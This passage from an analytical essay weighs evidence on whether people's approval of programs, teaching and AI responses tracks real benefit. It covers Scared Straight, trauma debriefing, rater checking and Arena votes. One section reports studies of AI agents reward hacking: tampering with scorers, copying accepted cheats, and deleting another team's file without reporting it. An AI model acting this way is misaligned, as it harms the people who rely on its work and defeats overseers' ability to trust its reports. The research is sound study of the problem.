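Some of the 22 may be flukes. When a program has no effect, the usual significance test flags it as harmful about 2.5% of the time, so 645 tests of useless programs would produce about 16 false alarms. The real number should be lower because many of these programs worked, but chance could explain a good part of the total. Only three of the 22 evaluations assigned people at random. In the other 19, the people in the program may have been more likely to offend from the start. Welsh and Rocque warn against treating one bad result as proof of a harmful program. Ten of the 22 evaluations also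 reported neutral or good effects on other outcomes.

The count could also be too low. The Campbell reviewers found 15 of the 22 harmful results in unpublished reports, so a search of journals alone would have missed most of them. The count still leaves out evaluations that nobody wrote up or that the reviewers never found. Small evaluations can also fail to detect real harm, because only a large effect will reach statistical significance.

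The Cambridge-Somerville study was not in any of the 15 reviews. Mentoring is the closest match to Cabot's "directed friendship". Of the 20 mentoring evaluations, seven found an improvement, 13 found no clear difference, and none found significant harm. So the lack of benefit in the Cambridge-Somerville study looks typical for this kind of program, but the harm McCord reported looks unusual.

Welsh and Rocque did not record what participants thought of the programs, so their 3.4% is not the share of popular programs that do harm, and their data can't be used to calculate that share. Comparing opinion with outcome requires looking at individual programs.

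### Scared Straight

In the 1970s, men serving life sentences in a New Jersey prison began trying to frighten visiting teenagers away from crime, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder. The 1979 television documentary Scared Straight reported that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months after visiting, but it gave no figures for similar teenagers who had not visited. More than 30 jurisdictions copied the program.

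Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, found nine trials of prison visits, with 946 young people in all. Researchers had assigned participants to a visit or to no program, nearly always at random. In the seven trials that reported how many in each group went on to offend, the pooled odds of offending were 1.72 times as high among the visitors (95% interval 1.13 to 2.62). If 30 of every 100 teenagers would have offended without a visit, that ratio implies that about 42 would have offended with one.

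All seven Scared Straight trials leaned towards harm, but only two results were statistically significant on their own. Welsh and Rocque's method therefore counts two harmful effects and five null ones, although the pooled results point to harm. Other programs in the 61% may also have small harms or benefits that individual trials did not detect.

The New Jersey trial had the most dramatic result, with 41% of visitors and 11% of controls committing new offences. It was also the least reliable, because three of the eleven agencies that referred teenagers did not follow the random assignment. Without this trial, the pooled odds ratio falls to 1.47 (1.03 to 2.11), which is still significant, but only barely.

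Researchers in Illinois also measured opinion. They assigned 161 young people to a prison tour or no program, then surveyed and interviewed participants, parents and teachers, who supported the program unanimously. The inmates were enthusiastic too. Police later had contact with 17% of the young people who took the tour and 12% of those who did not. A five-point gap could easily be chance in a trial of that size, but unanimous support is still hard to reconcile with a program that at best made no visible difference. The evidence of harm comes from the pooled trials, and the evidence of approval comes mostly from this one.

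Two other trials suggest that politeness towards the organisers is only part of the problem. In California, participants scored better than controls on all eight measures of attitude, yet police arrested 81% of them within a year, against 67% of the controls. In Texas, young people in the program reported less delinquency than the controls did, but court records showed more delinquency in the program group, though neither difference was significant.

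### Debriefing after trauma

Psychological debriefing is a single session, usually held within days of an accident or other shock, in which a professional encourages someone to describe what happened and how it felt. It was common for years before anyone tested it properly, partly because it seemed obvious that talking would help.

The best trial for comparing satisfaction with outcome took place in a Melbourne maternity hospital. *Randomised controlled trial of midwife led debriefing to reduce maternal depression* (Small, Lumley and colleagues, 2000) reports on 1,041 women who had given birth by caesarean section or with forceps or vacuum extraction. Half, chosen at random, talked about the birth with an experienced midwife for up to an hour. Six months later, 94% of the debriefed women who answered rated the session as helpful or very helpful, but 17% of the debriefed group scored as depressed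 on a standard questionnaire, compared with 14% of the others.

That difference was not significant (odds ratio 1.24, confidence interval 0.87 to 1.77), but the interval rules out the one-third cut in depression that the researchers had hoped for. The debriefed women also did worse on seven of eight general health scales, though only the difference in how much emotional problems interfered with daily life was significant. These outcomes are less independent than an arrest record because the women reported their own health, but the questions were not about the debriefing.

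On the same questionnaire, both groups reported how happy they were with their hospital care overall. Among the debriefed women 29% were very happy, compared with 28% of the others. Comparing the debriefed women's opinions with a control group's gave a reasonable answer, which was that debriefing had made no difference to how they felt about their care. The 94% had no such comparison because it came from a question that only the debriefed women could answer.

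*Midwife-led debriefing after operative birth* (Small, Lumley and Toomey, 2006) reports a follow-up of the women four to six years after the birth. About half replied, and the two groups did not differ significantly in mental or physical health, so any harm from the session seems to have faded.

The evidence for lasting harm comes largely from a smaller trial in Oxford. Hobbs, Mayou and colleagues (1996), in *A randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing*, assigned 106 people in hospital after road accidents to an hour's debriefing or to none, and found no benefit at four months. Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (2000), in *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims*, followed up 61 of them after three years. The debriefed patients had more psychiatric symptoms, more pain and more trouble with everyday life than the control group. Among the patients most troubled by memories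 of the accident at the start, those who had been debriefed were still troubled, while those in the control group had recovered.

That last comparison involves only about 17 people. The debriefed patients also had worse arm and leg injuries, and 20% of them reported major chronic health problems at three years, compared with 3% of the controls. An hour-long conversation is unlikely to have caused that gap. Most of the differences remained after statistical adjustment for injury, some only marginally, but adjustment in a sample this small can't substitute for well-balanced groups.

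The Oxford researchers did not report what patients thought of the session, but Bisson (2000) did in *The Effectiveness of Psychological Debriefing for Victims of Acute Burn Trauma*, a trial at a burns unit in Wales. Of the debriefed patients who answered, 52% said the session had been definitely useful, but they did no better than those who rated it lower. Thirteen months after the burn, 26% of the debriefed group had post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 11% of the controls. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and, as in the Oxford study, the debriefed group had been more badly hurt to begin with.

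Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002), in *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, reviewed 15 trials of single-session debriefing, found no evidence that it prevented PTSD, and recommended ending compulsory debriefing. The evidence that debriefing does harm is less consistent. *Stress debriefing after childbirth*, another Australian trial, found no benefit and no adverse effects. *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, a meta-analysis of debriefing after traumatic events at work, included four controlled studies that found a significant benefit and one that found significant harm, but it found no consistent benefit overall. Debriefing is therefore a good example of people praising something that doesn't work, but it is less clear that it harms them.

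### Three correlations that are easy to confuse

People know about Scared Straight and debriefing because they failed, so they are weak evidence of how often ratings mislead. Some fields routinely collect both ratings and results, so researchers can calculate the correlation between them. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the rating doesn't help predict the result, at least when the prediction is a straight line. But "the correlation between satisfaction and outcomes" can mean three different things.

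- The *within-program correlation* tells us whether the happier participants in a program end up with better results than the less happy ones.
- The *between-program correlation* tells us whether programs with higher average ratings have better average effects.
- The *individual-effect correlation* tells us whether people who rate a program highly are the ones it helped most.

Satisfaction and measured outcomes can correlate perfectly within a program that harms everyone in it. Suppose four people take a course meant to improve their health, which is measured from 0 to 100. Each person rates the course by how healthy they feel at the end.

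| Participant | Health without the course | Health with the course | Effect of the course | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40 | 38 | −2 | 2 |
| Bill | 55 | 51 | −4 | 3 |
| Carol | 70 | 64 | −6 | 4 |
| Dan | 85 | 77 | −8 | 5 |

The course made all four people less healthy, and it hurt Dan the most, though he gave it full marks. The individual-effect correlation is −1. But an evaluator would see only the last column and the health scores with the course. These rise together in a straight line, so the within-program correlation is 1, and the evaluator might conclude that the course works well for people who engage with it.

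A rival course could raise everyone's health by three points but be dull, so that each person rates it one point lower than the harmful course. Its within-program correlation is also perfect. Its average rating is 2.5, against 3.5 for the harmful course, so anyone choosing by average rating would choose the harmful one.

The arithmetic behind this is short. Write $R$ for a person's rating, and as before let $Y_1$ be the person's outcome with the program and $Y_0$ the outcome without it. Covariance, the quantity from which a correlation is calculated, then splits into two parts:

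$$\mathrm{Cov}(R,\, Y_1 - Y_0) = \mathrm{Cov}(R,\, Y_1) - \mathrm{Cov}(R,\, Y_0).$$

A study of satisfaction within one program estimates $\mathrm{Cov}(R, Y_1)$, the covariance between ratings and participants' outcomes. To learn whether ratings track the program's effect, researchers would also need $\mathrm{Cov}(R, Y_0)$, the covariance between ratings and the outcomes the same people would have had without the program. Healthy, confident or well-prepared people may do well and give generous ratings whatever the program does for them. Nobody observes $Y_0$ for participants, so researchers can rarely calculate the correlation between ratings and individual effects.

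Bisson's trial had the same problem, with session length instead of ratings. Patients who had longer debriefings had more severe symptoms 13 months later (correlation 0.49), but they had also been more distressed beforehand (correlation 0.47). The first correlation therefore doesn't show that long sessions do damage, since these patients might have done just as badly after a short session or none.

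### Ratings and results in training, teaching and medicine

Employers often end a training course with a feedback form, and researchers have compared the answers with test scores and later performance. Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues (1997) pooled 34 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria*. How much trainees enjoyed a course had a correlation of 0.02 with what they knew at the end of it and 0.07 with how well they used the training at work. Their judgments of how useful the course was had stronger correlations, at 0.26 and 0.18. The wording of a question can evidently matter a good deal, and people seem to have some idea of whether training is relevant to their jobs, even when their enjoyment is almost unrelated to what they learn or use.

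*A Review and Meta-Analysis of the Nomological Network of Trainee Reactions* (Sitzmann, Brown and colleagues, 2008) used far more data, from 136 studies and about 27,000 trainees. Satisfied trainees became more motivated and confident during the course, but satisfaction was less closely related to what they learned. Both meta-analyses mainly examine correlations among trainees in the same program, so even their positive results may partly reflect good trainees who would have scored well and felt pleased after any course.

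University teaching offers better evidence, because students in different sections of a course often have different teachers but take the same exam. Researchers can then check whether students of better-rated teachers get better exam results. This is a between-program correlation, with each teacher treated as a program. An influential 1981 review estimated the correlation at 0.43. In *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) reanalysed the evidence, added newer studies, and found that small studies with implausibly large correlations had inflated the earlier estimate. After adjusting for this and for students' prior knowledge, they found no significant relationship between ratings and learning.

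In most of these studies students could choose their section, so popular teachers may have attracted different students. The US Air Force Academy avoids that problem by assigning students to professors at random in its compulsory courses. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, followed more than 10,000 of its students. Professors whose students did well in the introductory course received better ratings, but students of the highly rated professors tended to do worse in the more advanced courses that followed. This may be because some professors taught closely to the exam, which pleased students and raised their marks but left them with a shallower grasp of the subject.

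Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, found that students' sense of how much they had learned could disagree with their test scores within a single class session. They assigned 149 students in introductory physics at Harvard to either a polished lecture or a class in which they worked through the same material as problems in small groups. The groups swapped methods for a second topic. After the problem-solving classes, students scored nearly half a standard deviation higher on a test but rated their learning slightly more than half a standard deviation lower, because they took the effort of solving problems as a sign of confusion and the lecture's fluency as a sign that they understood.

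Of these studies, this experiment comes closest to testing whether people can tell which of two options helps them more. Even after trying both, the students tended to rank them in the wrong order. However, they had not yet seen their test results, and the researchers found that explaining early on why active learning feels harder could improve students' attitudes towards it. This error may therefore be easier to correct than a mistake about how one's life would have gone.

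In medicine, the evidence is mixed. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used survey data on nearly 52,000 American adults and tracked deaths among a large subset. The most satisfied quarter of patients spent more on prescription drugs and died at a rate 26% higher than the least satisfied quarter (confidence interval 5% to 53%), after adjustment for health and other differences. This may be because some doctors give patients whatever they ask for. It may also be because very sick people often see a doctor regularly and come to value the relationship, and a survey can't fully measure how sick they are.

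*A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience and clinical safety and effectiveness* (Doyle, Lennox and Bell, 2013) covered 55 studies and found mostly positive associations. Patients with better experiences tended to have better health, both self-reported and objectively measured, and were more likely to follow their treatment. Many of the studies used questions about specific experiences, such as whether the doctor explained things clearly. Patients are well placed to answer such questions, and the experiences could plausibly affect recovery. But healthier patients may also have smoother visits. Most of the evidence on both sides is observational, but the review is at least a strong reason not to treat the higher death rate Fenton found among satisfied patients as the general rule.

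### A starting estimate for AI

For approval training, it matters whether people benefit more from the responses they like more, so the closest equivalent is the correlation between satisfaction and outcomes across programs. Studies of university teaching are therefore more relevant than feedback forms from staff training. They are also more relevant than the evidence on Scared Straight or debriefing, which in each case covers one popular program without a less popular one for comparison.

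Before considering evidence about AI itself, a reasonable guess for the correlation between satisfaction and measured outcomes is between 0 and 0.3. This range is a judgment based on a mixed set of studies, not a pooled result. Studies of teaching suggest a value near 0, and usefulness ratings in staff training suggest one near 0.3. Carrell and West's results for advanced courses suggest that the correlation can be negative when the benefit arrives late.

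Correlations of this size are easier to picture as choices. If approval and benefit both follow bell curves and have a correlation of $r$, the chance that the better-liked of two randomly chosen responses is also the more beneficial is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

The chance that the response people prefer is also the better one is 50% at $r = 0$, about 56% at $r = 0.2$ and 60% at $r = 0.3$. At the two higher values, choosing by approval would do some good on average but would still pick the worse response at least four times in ten. If the pattern in crime prevention holds here, responses that people like but that do little for them should be more common than responses that people like but that hurt them.

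There are good reasons to expect approval to do better than this for AI. A rater usually compares two answers to the same question, so a generous mood or a talent for the subject affects both answers equally and cannot create a false correlation between approval and quality. The answers may also differ more in quality than university teachers do, since universities rarely employ people who get basic facts wrong. Correlations shrink when everyone being rated is fairly competent, but a rater choosing between a working recipe and a garbled one will nearly always choose correctly. That advantage should fade as models improve, because developers will increasingly ask raters to choose between two good-looking answers.

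Much of what people want from an assistant, such as a translated paragraph, is useful immediately. Ratings at the Air Force Academy tracked results on the first exam. If user ratings of AI also tracked immediate results, that would favour the task-dependent view.

Other differences suggest that the human evidence is too optimistic a guide to AI training. Students and patients rate something they experienced themselves, often over weeks or months, while paid raters usually have no such experience of what they rate. The physics experiment is a warning for AI tutors in particular, since raters comparing two explanations side by side can prefer a smooth one to one that makes the student do the work.

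## Whether AI answers can be checked, and whether the people rating them check

The physics students at Harvard rated their lessons before they saw their test scores, which helps explain why they preferred the less effective one. Many people who rate AI responses could avoid that mistake by checking first. A programmer can run the code, and a student can put the answer back into the equation. Wei's account of verification depends on checks like these. But a check improves a rating only if it exists, the rater can carry it out, and the rater does so before rating.

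### Three ratings that nobody checked

A woman asks an assistant whether to move to another city with a man she has been seeing for eight months. One response encourages her to move, and another advises her to wait a year. She can look up rents and train times, but no expert or later event can show which response was better, because she will see how only one of the choices turns out. The boys in Cabot's program were in the same position.

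Some AI answers can be checked, but not by the person rating them. Suppose a man takes metformin, a common diabetes drug, and a blood test puts his kidney function at 52 on the standard scale, which is below normal. He asks an AI whether he should stop taking the drug and gets two responses. One tells him to stop at once, and the other tells him to keep taking it and have the test repeated. A pharmacist could quickly tell which is right, because published guidance generally allows metformin at 52 and advises stopping it below 30. But the man doesn't know the guidance, and the advice to stop sounds more careful. A paid rater who doesn't know where to look couldn't check the answers either.

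A programmer asks for a function that removes duplicate addresses from a mailing list and gets two responses to compare. One treats "Ann@example.com" and "ann@example.com" as two people, so Ann would get every newsletter twice. The programmer could discover this in thirty seconds by trying the function on six addresses, but she reads both responses, votes for the one with tidier comments, and doesn't run the code until after lunch.

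The share of ratings that rest on a check is the product of three numbers:

$$k = P(\text{a check exists}) \times P(\text{rater is able} \mid \text{exists}) \times P(\text{rater checks first} \mid \text{able}).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 50% of requests have answers that can be checked, that raters are able to check 60% of those, and that they actually check 40% of the ones they can. Then only 12% of ratings rest on a check. If raters always pick the better response when they check and pick it 55% of the time when they don't, about 60% of ratings will be right. Better technology might make 80% of requests checkable instead of 50%, which would raise that figure to about 64%. Getting raters to check 80% of what they can, instead of 40%, would raise it to about 66%. So in this example, raters' habits matter at least as much as the nature of the tasks.

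### How much of what people ask can be checked

The largest study of consumer use is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard. It draws on 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. United Nations University's summary of the results, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, puts practical guidance at around 29% of interactions, including tutoring, which accounts for roughly 10% of all messages. Seeking information had grown from 14% to 24%. The working paper also put writing at 24%, computer programming at 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection at 1.9%.

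Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) covers a different group of users and sorts conversations by the type of output the user gets. In ordinary chat and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks, explanations were the most common output (17% of conversations), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Overall, written work made up about a third of conversations, conversational outputs such as explanations and guidance another third, and code and technical work about a sixth.

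Neither study measured whether anyone could check the responses, so the table below gives a rough estimate based on their categories. The strict count includes only work that software can usually test. The generous count adds factual questions, explanations, tutoring and half of all writing. It includes only half because readers can check a translation or summary against its source, but a wedding speech has no source.

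| Kind of task | Claude chat and Cowork, 2026 | ChatGPT, consumers, 2025 | Strict count | Generous count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and technical work | about 17% | about 4% | all | all |
| Facts, explanations, tutoring | about 17% | about 34% | none | all |
| Documents and other writing | about 33% | about 24% | none | half |
| Guidance and advice | about 16% | about 19% | none | none |
| Everything else | about 17% | about 19% | none | none |
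| **Checkable in total** | | | **17% Claude, 4% ChatGPT** | **about 50% for both** |

So a reasonable upper estimate is that somebody could check the responses in about half of chat use, and software could check far fewer. The two generous totals match closely partly by luck, since their categories don't line up exactly.

Sorting the tasks differently would change the totals. "Why is the sky blue?" and "Why does my father drink?" both call for explanations, but only the first has an answer in a textbook. Even coding is hard to count. The June index puts code and technical work at about a sixth of conversations, whereas The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* gives coding's share in Anthropic's February data as 35%. Some of the difference may be a real change, because Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) noted that coding was moving out of the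 chat product and into automated workflows. But some of it probably comes from how the conversations were classified. When a programmer asks why a program crashes, the conversation can be counted as coding or as explanation.

The June shares also leave out Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and companies that build their own products on Claude. Including them would raise the checkable share considerably. Advice is a small share of use but still accounts for a large number of conversations. If relationships and personal reflection make up 1.9% of 2.5 billion daily messages, that is nearly 50 million messages a day. Anthropic also found that use shifts at weekends from business correspondence and slide decks towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice.

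### What raters do before they vote

The best-known public ratings of AI come from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can compare models for free. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway the voter. But visitors don't have to check either answer before voting, and their votes count the same whether they do or not.

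Some people vote before they have had time to read the answers. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a similar site that collected votes for four days, online and at a conference on language models in San Francisco. The organisers counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and they ignored browsers whose votes mostly failed that test. They kept 1,291 of 1,685 votes, discarding nearly a quarter. Not every discarded vote was careless, because the organisers also filtered out votes that looked noisy, and a voter can sometimes see at once that an answer is useless. Still, many of these voters were probably language-model researchers, who know better than most why careful votes matter. Even the votes that were kept show only that the voter had time to read the answers, not that they checked them.

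*Search Arena* (2025) gathered more than 12,000 votes on models that search the web and cite their sources, so voters could open the citations. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons again. Excluding ties, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The paper used this to show that users weren't voting at random, and it explicitly doesn't treat the preferred answer as the correct one.

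Users and experts agreed 68% of the time. If the experts were always right, the users were right 68% of the time. If both groups were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each was right with probability $q$, where $q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.68$, which gives $q = 0.8$. Both estimates could be too high if users and experts shared a liking for neat formatting.

People find more flaws when they are given time to look. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 researchers for 90 minutes each while the researchers used an AI tool that writes literature reports tailored to the user's own papers. The researchers were satisfied with 73% of what it produced, but they identified nine kinds of flaw, such as a profile that overstated what the user knew. They knew their own work and had an interviewer waiting for their opinion, so they were able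 and willing to check. AI judges never predicted the researchers' satisfaction better than guessing the most common rating every time would have, which is another reason not to replace users with AI judges.

People may have fewer chances to check an AI's work when they use agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. In Anthropic's June data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article went through 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. The Claude Code user may read the finished post carefully, but has had none of the chat user's twelve earlier chances to notice something going wrong.

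### Whether votes follow correctness

Raters who don't check may still recognise a good answer. Fradkin, Si and Zervas tested this in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), using 128,317 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. An AI judge scored every response from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy. The researchers then estimated how much accuracy, length, formatting and tone each affected the vote, using the same type of formula that turns a preference model's scores into probabilities.

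The table shows how often an average user would choose the first response in each pair if the two were otherwise equal. The figures for the third and fifth pairs follow from the published estimates.

| First response | Second response | Chance of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 10 | Accuracy 7 | 57% |
| Accuracy 7 | Accuracy 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy 10 | Accuracy 3 | about 79% |
| Longer by one standard deviation | Ordinary length | 60% |
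| Accuracy 7 and longer | Accuracy 10, ordinary length | about 52% |

Judging by the spread of lengths in the data, adding one standard deviation of length makes a response roughly three times as long. So voters usually reject a bad answer, but they barely distinguish a perfect answer from a slightly flawed one. Extra length can make up for the flaw. On prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win, accuracy matters even less, and the 57% falls to 54%. The researchers estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight.

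Voters probably care about accuracy somewhat more than this. The AI judge sometimes scores answers wrongly, which can make voters who chose the better answer look as if they ignored accuracy. A second AI judge put 81% of responses in the same broad band (low, middle or high) as the first, but often disagreed about intermediate scores. Preferring longer answers is also not always a bias, since a longer answer may contain something the user needed.

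Approval looks better when whole models are compared. The average accuracy of a model's answers had a correlation of 0.66 with its score on an index of mathematics, science and code benchmarks. Models with higher benchmark scores also won slightly more votes than their accuracy and style would explain, with ten extra points on the index corresponding to a 53% chance of winning. A leaderboard built from votes can therefore put models in a roughly sensible order. But differences between models accounted for only 9% of the variation in accuracy, and the rest was between answers from the same model. Approval training mostly compares answers from one model, so a good leaderboard is little reason to trust it. Correlations between and within social programs pose the same problem, except that there the reassuring correlation is the one within programs, while here it is the one between models.

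Fradkin and colleagues also simulated a service that picks, from ten models' responses, the one that best suits each user's tastes. Its choices would beat the best single model 65% of the time, but the models it chose averaged 63 on the benchmark index, compared with 70 for that single model. The simulated users value accuracy, so the service doesn't simply give them falsehoods, but a company that tailored its responses to each user's votes could raise approval while relying on models that score lower on tests with known answers.

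People can also prefer an answer that misleads them when the task has a known solution. Kabir and colleagues reported in 2024 that programmers sometimes preferred ChatGPT's wrong answers to correct human ones, but the model they tested is long out of date. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave 126 people 300 mathematics and trivia questions, with two AI-written plans for solving each one. People said which plan they thought would help them more, then received one of the two at random and tried to answer the question with it. The researchers recorded their accuracy and time.

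The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the mathematics questions and 56% of the trivia questions. Those figures correspond to correlations of about 0.06 and 0.18, using the formula that converts a correlation into a chance of choosing correctly. Both are within the range of 0 to 0.3 that the evidence from human services suggested. In one mathematics question, every user chose a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct one with a redundant last step. Individuals didn't know what suited them personally either, since they did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had picked.

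These percentages are imprecise because each subject had only about 150 questions, which gives a sampling error of roughly eight points either way. The researchers also estimated each plan's helpfulness from about seven attempts, and errors in those estimates push the agreement towards 50%. People may therefore judge plans somewhat better than chance, but a large advantage is unlikely, even though every question had a correct answer and everyone had a calculator or a search engine. Like the programmer who voted before lunch, they had to choose a plan before trying it.

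The study also tested six preference models, which were better at predicting what users would like than what would help them. One of them matched users' preferences on 67% of the mathematics questions but picked the more helpful plan on only 51%. An assistant trained on that model's ratings would learn almost nothing about which plans work, though it would learn a good deal about which ones people like.

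### Tests that models pass without doing the job

Software can check some answers in place of unreliable human raters, but it checks only what its author thought to test. A model can learn to pass those tests without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and two of Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. At the other extreme, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Faisal explains that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and counts several kinds of cheating, including tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal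 in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting what it had done. A simple check would have passed the work, because the disk space was free.

The range from 0.8% to 62.8% suggests that developers can train a model to work on checkable tasks without making it cheat habitually. But 25 scenarios can't represent everyday use, so they don't show how often models cheat there.

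Instructions also affect whether models cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six leading models, with more than 20,000 agents. When Vaid told agents that work which passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. A verifiable reward sets much the same rule during training. But Vaid studied finished models responding to instructions, so the 33% is not an estimate of how much cheating results from training on tests.

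Code can also pass its tests without cheating and still be unacceptable to any colleague. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark that grades whether the people who maintain a software project would merge an AI's changes into it. More than 20 experienced developers each spent over 40 hours per task writing the criteria. Some criteria are "blocking", which means a solution that fails any of them scores zero. Others cover what a competent colleague would do unasked. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the program and a sibling part has the same bug, a thorough solution fixes both.

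The best model at the October launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, and in November Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. Each score is an average over many criteria, not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge, but the scores still show that the best models miss much of what maintainers want. A user who ran the program once and saw that it worked would be unable to tell whether most of these requirements had been met.

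Human work doesn't always meet this standard either. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differed from the one the project had adopted, and in one case an automated audit found a security hole in the adopted code. This partly supports the sceptical view. The maintainers' careful criteria show that expert opinion can become a fairly reliable check, and Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that the first version of the benchmark had an 81% lower false-positive rate than an older test, SWE-Bench Pro. But such a check takes forty hours a task, far longer than giving a thumbs-up.

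Even a perfect test of correctness would not measure how much an answer helps. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts that used the least helpful plans in their study, and found that most failed because people or AI agents carried out correct steps badly. Training on correctness alone would reward a correct plan that is too hard to follow as highly as one that people could use.

### The selection argument

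All this evidence about code, mathematics and facts says the most about the tasks for which developers need approval least. The point can be made into an argument against taking comfort from checkable tasks:

1. Where software can check an answer, developers can train on a verifiable reward.
2. They therefore give approval less weight on those tasks.
3. Approval keeps most of its influence in advice, emotional support and conversation, where often nobody can check the answer.
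4. So evidence that approval works well on checkable tasks says little about how well it works where it shapes the assistant most.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose half of all requests are checkable, and that approval picks the better response 75% of the time on those and 55% of the time on the rest. A study that sampled requests evenly would find approval right 65% of the time. Now suppose developers train on approval for a fifth of the checkable requests and for all of the others. Of every 100 requests, that leaves 10 checkable ones and 50 uncheckable ones, and approval is right on

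$$\frac{10 \times 0.75 + 50 \times 0.55}{60} \approx 58\%$$

of them. Raters haven't become worse at judging. Developers have simply stopped asking them the questions they were good at. The assistant may well have improved overall, because a better signal now trains it on most checkable requests, but the approval that remains is less reliable than the average suggests.

DeepSeek's training of R1 fits the first two steps well, but the division isn't always so clear. Developers of coding assistants still have reasons to collect approval, because correct code can be badly explained or hard to maintain, and a correct plan can be hard to follow. Approval will therefore keep some influence over checkable tasks, including some of its bias toward length and polish.

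The third step needs a larger correction, because developers also use AI judges on tasks that nobody can check, and human approval may not be the main signal there. Neither human raters nor AI judges can check how the woman's move will turn out. A more accurate version of the step is that on these tasks every available signal is a person's or an AI's opinion of how the response looks. With that change the argument still holds, and it no longer depends on how much weight developers give to human raters.

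The boundary between checkable and uncheckable work can move. A developer can deal with the programmer's mistake by paying raters to run code before they vote, and with the metformin question by hiring pharmacists or having doctors write criteria like those in FrontierCode. Both fixes cost money, but neither needs a scientific advance. The woman's question is different, because no expert knows how her life would have gone if she had stayed. As developers make these fixes, the requests left to unaided judgment will increasingly resemble Cabot's program, but there will be fewer of them, so the precedent could apply to less of what people ask.

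For now, the remaining share is not small. Guidance and advice make up roughly a sixth to a fifth of chat use in both studies, not counting personal explanations. The argument therefore weakens the sceptical view wherever that view treats success in coding as evidence about advice. It supports the task-dependent view, but offers little support for the carry-over view in the other half of chat use.

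### Whether skill and honesty carry over

What a model learns from checkable work may improve its other responses too. For example, learning to reason carefully about proofs may help it reason about a medical history, and learning to report when its code fails may make it more likely to point out that a user's account of a quarrel gives only one side. If so, developers wouldn't need a reliable signal on every kind of task, and the selection argument would matter much less.

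There is decent evidence that skill spreads. Fradkin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between models' performance on benchmarks with known answers and their accuracy on questions typed by members of the public, so models that do well on hard tests also tend to give ordinary people more accurate answers. That correlation doesn't show that training on verifiable rewards caused the improvement, since models with high scores also tend to be larger and newer. It also covers only accuracy, which is most of what the man with the blood test needs but a small part of what the woman needs. Leike reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which is a reason to doubt that skill spreads to every kind of task by itself.

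The evidence on honesty is mostly about models behaving dishonestly. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the Gray Swan results, mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Vaid found something similar without any training. Of the agents that had seen another agent's cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. Habits can evidently carry over from one task to another. So a model that learns to work honestly on tasks that can be checked might be more honest elsewhere, but a badly designed test could also teach it dishonesty that shows up in its advice.

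Good habits may not generalize as easily as bad ones. Honesty about code could be as separate from honesty about people as praise and agreement were in the models that Vennemeyer and colleagues studied. Gray Swan's tracker could provide a first test because it measures both cheating on tasks and sycophancy. If honesty is a general trait, the models that cheat least should also flatter least. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 18.6% for cheating and 17.0% for sycophancy, but it would take many models to show a pattern, and even then the pattern could exist because careful developers worked on both problems.

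Skill can also transfer from one kind of task to another without changing what raters reward. A more capable model might ask the woman whether she would have work in the new city, which she hasn't mentioned, before giving an opinion. That would probably help her. But if raters prefer the response that congratulates her on finding love, approval training will teach the model to leave the question out.

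## Whether more feedback, and faster feedback, corrects the error

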